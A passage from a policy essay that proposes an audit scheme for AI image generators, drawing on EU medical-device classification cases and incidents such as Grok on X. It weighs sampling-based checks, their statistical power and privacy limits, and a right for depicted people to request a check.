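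The platform's declared purpose makes no difference here, and the police can't avoid the audit by calling the tool a drawing aid. The advertising studio faces light requirements. That is reasonable for stereotyping, which the client can see, but less so for reuse, where the risk also depends on the number of pictures. Only the fixed audit and the web search cover the studio's share of that risk.

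The sample for the platform needn't be enormous. If 3 per cent of pictures were abusive, a random sample of 5,000 would contain about 150, give or take 24. If new safeguards halved the rate, the next sample would contain about 75, give or take 17, so the regulator could be confident that the change was real.

The checks on pictures in circulation are the weakest point of the scheme. They are its only defence once a picture has left its original setting, but the public body can't sample private messages and may be unable to trace an unmarked picture to any model. If someone downloads a model and runs it at home, there is no provider whose output anyone could sample.

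Even on an open platform, the sample can mislead. Fontana and colleagues could no longer retrieve the pictures from 1,436 conversations, possibly because X or the users had removed them. If all of these had been abusive, the true share would have been almost 6 per cent instead of 3. To avoid such losses, the public body would have to save pictures as soon as they appeared, including sexual pictures of people who never agreed to them. It could also ask private apps for random samples, but then innocent users would lose some privacy. I would rather a regulator admit this gap than read everyone's messages to close it.

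### The earlier cases side by side

The scheme borrows from eight earlier cases, four from device law and four involving image generators.

| Case | What set the stringency | Who contested it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast and joint implants | The type of product, after the Commission moved it to class III | France and the UK asked for the higher class; the makers' association complained about the joints | PIP hid its unapproved gel during announced visits |
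| Skin app | The stated purpose, under Rule 11 | A competitor | The maker certified itself in class I, and returned with a new purpose after the ban |
| Brain stimulators | Whether the stated purpose was medical | A manufacturer and researchers | The Commission relied on five weak sources, and the class outlasted the review |
| Home and bedside tests | The purpose and who carries out the test | Mostly nobody; the notified bodies' association questioned the class of Covid-19 tests | There were too few auditors, and professional tests can still reach lay people |
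| Synthetic CTs | The medical purpose | No public dispute | Similar products got different classes, and hospitals had to find unsuitable patients themselves |
| Image generators under the AI Act | A list of uses, and computing power for models | Legal scholars, and companies that wanted less duplication | Most listed uses need no outside audit, and public image apps aren't on the list |
| Grok on X | The size of the platform | The Commission and Ofcom, after a public outcry | X's yearly risk reports never mentioned Grok, and abuse continued after the January limits |
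| Pictures of Gaza | The stock library's own rules | Journalists and users | The AI label stayed behind when the picture moved |

Hardly anyone in the third column had been harmed by a product. Elisabeth Schmitt sued over her PIP implants, but only after surgeons had removed them. Most of the others were competitors, manufacturers, officials or reporters, who had their own reasons to act and the resources to do so. A woman who finds a fake picture of herself has no business interest at stake and no legal department. The combined scheme should therefore let people shown in generated pictures ask the public body to check the product that made the pictures, and require the body to answer.
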